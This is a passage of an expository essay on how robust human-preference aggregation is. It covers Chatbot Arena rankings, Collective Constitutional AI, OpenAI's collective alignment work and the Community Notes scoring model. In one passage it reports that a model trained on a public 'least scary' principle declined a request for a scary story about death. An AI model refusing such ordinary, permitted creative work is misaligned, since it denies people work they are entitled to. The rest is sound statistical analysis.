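Much of the fragility comes from close scores at the top. After the researchers removed every vote involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, they had to delete 38 votes to displace the top-ranked model. For a model with 1,800 comparisons, about the average in this dataset, and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, deleting two upsets raises the score by about 0.005. That moves its expected share against an equal opponent from 50% to 50.1%. If two votes can reverse the order of two models, the models were practically tied, and someone who picks the wrong one loses very little.

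Reversing a vote imitates a labelling error more closely than deleting it. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three votes changes the leader of Chatbot Arena, and reversing 46 changes the leader of MT-bench. Their search needed five deletions to change the leader of Chatbot Arena, compared with two in the earlier study, and 179 for WebDev Arena, compared with 18. These counts are best read as upper limits on the number of votes required.

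Random errors affect rankings much less. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of votes, about 575 of them, the leader of Chatbot Arena stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader never changed on any other leaderboard they tested. More noise does reorder close competitors. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) showed that some models can move by up to five places if 10% of votes come from people who answer carelessly or want to promote a model.

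Even without bad votes, scores vary by chance. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* discusses a case in which the same model took part twice and scored 1,069 and 1,054. The confidence intervals overlapped, and with that gap the higher-scoring copy would be expected to win 52% of votes against the other.

### What Arena reports and what it removes

Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bounds are above its lower bound. If the top model's interval overlaps only those of the next two models, its range is 1 to 3.

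The intervals make the result more stable, but deletions can still change it. Under an earlier ranking based on the intervals, 29 deletions were enough to bring another model into the tie for first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. Around 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, for instance, the number of deletions needed rose from 2 to 19.

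Arena also tries to remove bad votes before it fits the scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has discarded votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns since September 2025. It also filters out duplicate votes and conversations that reveal a model's identity. When it began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can appear on the leaderboard.

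In May 2026 Arena reported two systematic errors in votes from a new source, ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each, so that in effect

$$P(\text{left over right}) = \sigma(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}} + g + hs),$$

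where $g$ is the advantage of the left position, $s$ records which answer comes from the same company, and $h$ is the size of that advantage. The fit can separate position from quality because the same model appears sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. But if a bias follows a model everywhere, such as voters' liking for its confident tone, the fit counts it as quality.

Arena infers its scores from votes on single pairs of answers. It doesn't have voters' complete rankings and can't recover them from these comparisons alone. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the other, rankings vary much more, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, and everyone ranks *f* fourth. Each model beats every later one by 60 to 40 in both populations, so Bradley-Terry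 ranks the models the same way for both. If users try only the top three models, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of the first will miss theirs.

### Voting on a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to help choose the principles for a language model. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. They submitted 1,127 statements. Before the researchers compared any scores, moderators removed about three quarters of these, leaving 275. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that a constitution could not put into practice, such as reporting crimes.

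Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most about 139 for each remaining statement. Polis used the voting patterns to sort people into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 100% in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.60.

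The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, close to the median score of 0.70. They acknowledged that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off.

For a statement near the cut-off, luck matters a great deal. Suppose 87% of the larger group and 85% of the smaller one really agree with it, which makes its true score 0.74. With 90 votes from the larger group and 49 from the smaller, the measured score has a standard deviation of about

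$$\sqrt{0.85^2\cdot\frac{0.87\times0.13}{90} + 0.87^2\cdot\frac{0.85\times0.15}{49}} \approx 0.054.$$

The true score is less than 0.02 above the cut-off, so sampling error alone makes the statement fall below the cut-off 38% of the time. If confusing wording reverses 5% of the votes, the expected score falls to 0.68 and the statement fails 78% of the time. With four times as many votes, the failure rate would drop to 27% without the reversed votes but rise to 94% with them.

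The damage depends on errors being more common for this statement than for others. If 5% of the votes on every statement were reversed, all the scores would fall, and so would a cut-off set by the number of ideas, to about 0.66. The statement would then miss the cut-off 40% of the time, almost the same as without response errors. Choosing a fixed number of statements, rather than all those above a fixed score, therefore protects against errors that are equally common across statements.

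One principle can visibly change a model's behaviour. The public's constitution included an instruction to choose the "least scary" response. The model trained on this constitution declined a request for a very scary story about death, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story. The researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences, so the example doesn't show how often the principle affects responses.

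Some statements failed because people disagreed, and they would have failed even with perfect measurement. Two examples are that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups.

The votes and the selected statements were recorded, but the opinion groups and each statement's support in the wider population are estimates. The average participant voted on about one in seven of the 275 statements, so there is no complete set of preferences to compare with the result. The researchers also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, and they had no direct measure of how closely the trained model followed those instructions.

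OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers, and separately a language model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt, without a numerical cut-off.

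It is hard to tell how much of the remaining 20% is real disagreement. The small repeat study of chatbot comparisons implied an error rate of 20% per answer. If agreement here means ordering two responses the same way, errors at that rate would limit agreement to 80% even if the Model Spec matched everyone's true preferences. But the mismatches clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which suggests that careless answers were not the only cause. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, so it doesn't know whether they would have endorsed the rules inferred from their rankings.

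Asking people about finished rules would test that inference. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model whose Swiss developers wrote 11 principles and then asked 163 residents whether they agreed with them. This avoids a contest between principles near a cut-off, but people can respond only to principles the developers thought of. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, enough to make sampling error very small, but did not ask them to select rules.

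### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, also looks for agreement between groups, but it can wait for more ratings before it decides. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. *Birdwatch* was the system's earlier name and is also the title of the paper that introduced its model, *Birdwatch* (2022). The model predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

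$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is the user's leniency, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the model learns from the ratings. After accounting for these, $i_n$ measures the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, a note that only one side likes gets a strong viewpoint and a low $i_n$. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40, as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or below, and as needing more ratings if it is in between.

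Suppose 90 raters with viewpoint +1 all rate a note 1 (helpful), and 10 raters with viewpoint −1 all rate it 0. Before accounting for the note, the model predicts a rating of 0.4 from every rater. Fitting both groups' ratings requires $i_n + f_n = 0.6$ and $i_n - f_n = -0.4$, which gives $i_n = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.5$. The note does not qualify, although 90% of raters found it helpful. If the other ten had also rated it 1, $i_n$ would have been 0.6.

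This makes the result more sensitive to errors in the smaller camp. The two camps have equal weight in this example, so one mistaken rating among the ten moves $i_n$ by 0.05, nine times as much as one among the ninety. A simpler method, max-min agreement, has a related problem. It ranks each statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group, and that rate tends to be too low by chance. If 86% of both groups agree with a statement, the lower of the two rates averages about 83.5% in samples of 90 and 49 people. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied both methods to statements on which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had voted.

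Community Notes protects against small samples by pulling its estimates towards zero. When it fits the model, it adds a penalty proportional to

$$0.15\,i_n^2 + 0.03\,f_n^2$$

for each note. If $k$ raters, split equally between the camps, all find the note in the example helpful, its score is $0.6k/(k+c)$, where $c$ is the strength of the helpfulness penalty relative to one rating. The score passes 0.40 only when $k$ is at least $2c$.

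The penalty on helpfulness is also five times as large as the penalty on viewpoint. If all the ratings come from one camp, either helpfulness or viewpoint could explain them, and the explanation with the lowest total penalty makes the viewpoint term $f_n$ five times as large as the helpfulness term $i_n$. The helpfulness score then stays below 0.1, a sixth of 0.6, however many people from that camp rate the note. When evidence is thin, both forms of shrinkage make the system more likely to withhold a good note than to publish a bad one.

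*Birdwatch* reports a median of only four ratings per note in the early data and describes the estimates as noisy, so its researchers used only notes with at least five ratings and raters who had submitted at least ten. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists several further safeguards that X has since added, including a search for groups of users who rate together, predictions of which notes will change status, and a waiting period to collect more ratings for notes that provisionally qualify.

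Collecting more ratings can't correct a mistake about which divisions matter. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X limits viewpoint to a single dimension to keep its model from fitting noise. A note could therefore win support on both sides of the main divide even though people are split over it along a different one. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found two distinct clusters when it compared how similarly pairs of users rate. This supports the idea of opposed camps but does not show that a single dimension captures every important disagreement.

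The system observes only users' ratings, so, like the models in the food-donation project, it has to infer judgments that people never gave. The dataset in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* contains 34.6 million ratings from about 406,000 people on 373,000 notes, or roughly one in 4,400 possible ratings. An independent fact-checker could establish whether a note is accurate but could not determine whether the people who never rated it would have found it helpful.
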